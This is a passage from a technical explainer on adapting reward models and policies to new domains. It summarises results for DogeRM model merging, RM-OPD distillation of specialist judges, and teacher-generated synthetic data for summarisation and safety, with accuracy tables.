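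The table shows accuracy on three parts of *RewardBench*. The last column is the share of grade-school mathematics problems for which the reward model picked a correct answer out of 16.

| Reward model | Mathematics | Code | Chat Hard | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.2% | 78.9% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
| Merged with MetaMath | 79.6% | 85.7% | 44.5% | 40.7% |
| Merged with MAmmoTH | 85.2% | 84.1% | 44.7% | 40.5% |
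| Merged with a code model | 71.8% | 84.3% | 45.6% | Not tested |

Merging with the mathematics models MetaMath and MAmmoTH raised mathematics accuracy by 11 and 17 points, but lowered accuracy on Chat Hard by about 3 points. Best-of-16 results improved by about 5 points, which is better evidence that merging helped, since reward models can do well on *RewardBench* mathematics by choosing the shorter solution. With a reward model built on Mistral, merging raised the *RewardBench* mathematics score from 55% to 85% but improved best-of-16 results by only 2.4 points.

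*DogeRM* attributes the gains to the specialists' knowledge of their subjects. But merging with MetaMath raised accuracy on *RewardBench* code slightly more than merging with the code model did, so part of the improvement may come from reasoning skills that math and code share. Merging with the code model also made no difference when the reward model chose among 16 Python programs.

A developer needs some labelled pairs to choose the specialist's share of the weights, because accuracy falls if that share is too large. The researchers therefore tested training on those pairs instead. Fine-tuning the original reward model on a small set of mathematics pairs raised its *RewardBench* mathematics score only from 68.2% to 68.7%. Merging was much more effective with so few labels.

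Su and colleagues combine their separate judges for mathematics, code and safety through further training. Training one judge on all three domains at once would be simpler, but when they added safety data to a mixture of mathematics and code, average accuracy on mathematics fell from 84.7% to 81.8%.

In their method, RM-OPD, a new "student" judge learns from the three specialists. The student writes a judgment of a preference pair, and the specialist for that domain evaluates every token in it:

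signal = log P(token, specialist) − log P(token, student).

If the student gives a token a 20% chance and the specialist gives it 60%, the signal is +1.1 and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it 5%, the signal is −1.4 and training makes it less likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the whole judgment one reward for a correct verdict, without identifying which parts of the reasoning were sound.

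The student's mathematics judgments were long and supplied 63% of all tokens. Giving the three domains equal weight raised accuracy by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, with almost no loss in mathematics. Giving the specialists written criteria that the student did not see, such as checking for needless refusals, raised the overall average by 1.7 points. The table shows accuracy averaged over four tests per domain, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the base model.

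| Judge | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 73.7% | 62.9% | 59.9% |
| Specialist in that domain | 86.9% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| One judge, mixed training | 81.8% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| One judge, RM-OPD | 86.0% | 73.9% | 78.6% |

RM-OPD beat mixed training by an average of 3.3 points, but about half of this lead came from the written criteria, which mixed training did not use. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model, the student averaged 75.4% over 16 tests, compared with 71.5% for mixed training and 77.4% for the specialists.

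Outside the three domains, the student improved little or inconsistently. Its accuracy on chat was 61.0%, compared with 59.4% for the base model. At picking the best of several pieces of creative writing, it scored 52.3%, 5.3 points more than the judge with mixed training. But on pairs of creative writing from the same benchmark, it scored 65.0%, 2.7 points less than that judge. RM-OPD is therefore better suited to combining existing specialists than to extending a judge to a domain that has none. The specialists must also use the same tokens as the student, and their token probabilities must be available, which rules out many commercial models.

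### Adapting the policy instead

Developers usually adapt a reward model to get better answers from a policy. If a stronger language model can already write good answers in the new domain, the policy can learn from those answers directly. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested this approach on three changes of domain: from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence.

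A larger "teacher" model answered prompts from the new domain. The researchers then formed synthetic preference pairs by marking the teacher's answer as better than the dataset's original answer, without having a judge compare the two. The policy could imitate the teacher's answers, learn from the pairs, or do both.

The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred the summaries of a Llama 3.1 8B policy to the reference summaries. DPO is direct preference optimization.

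| Training | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the dataset's Reddit summaries | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| The same, then DPO on human preferences about Reddit summaries | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Imitating the teacher's Reddit summaries | 72.4% | 44.2% |
| Imitating the teacher's news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| The same, then DPO on synthetic news pairs | 95.8% | 78.5% |

Imitating the teacher's news summaries worked best on news, and adding preference training made the result slightly worse. A tenth of the synthetic data was enough to reach 83.7%, so this kind of adaptation can work with little synthetic data.

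Karouzos and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from using data from the right domain, because the teacher's news summaries helped far more on news than its Reddit summaries did. However, the news summaries also produced a better policy for Reddit, which relevance to the domain can't explain. They may have been better examples in general, or had qualities that GPT-5-nano prefers in any summary.

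In the safety test, adapting the reward model may have contributed little to the rise in safe answers. Llama policies trained by reinforcement learning gave safe answers to 39.5% of requests about violence when the reward model was trained on cybercrime data, and to 95.6% when it was trained on synthetic pairs about violence. But the second policy had also been trained first to imitate the teacher's answers. With OLMo 3 7B as the policy, imitation alone reached 95.6%.

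The benefit of an adapted reward model was clearer for the variety of summaries. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each news article and measured diversity as 1 minus their average similarity in meaning. Diversity was 0.46 for models trained to imitate the dataset's Reddit summaries and 0.07 to 0.08 for models given preference training directly on synthetic news pairs. Training a reward model on those pairs and using it for reinforcement learning gave a diversity of 0.22 to 0.25. The better of the two reinforcement learning methods still won 80.2% of comparisons on news.

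The policies wrote about unrelated articles in the same way, which suggests that the low diversity among their summaries of one article was not just consistency. Summaries of a food trend, a Greek island and a football dispute all began with "The article discusses". About 10% of summaries from the policy trained on synthetic pairs followed the teacher's template, compared with 0.2% of summaries written by people. GPT-5-nano judged each summary separately, so its win rates did not reflect this repetition.
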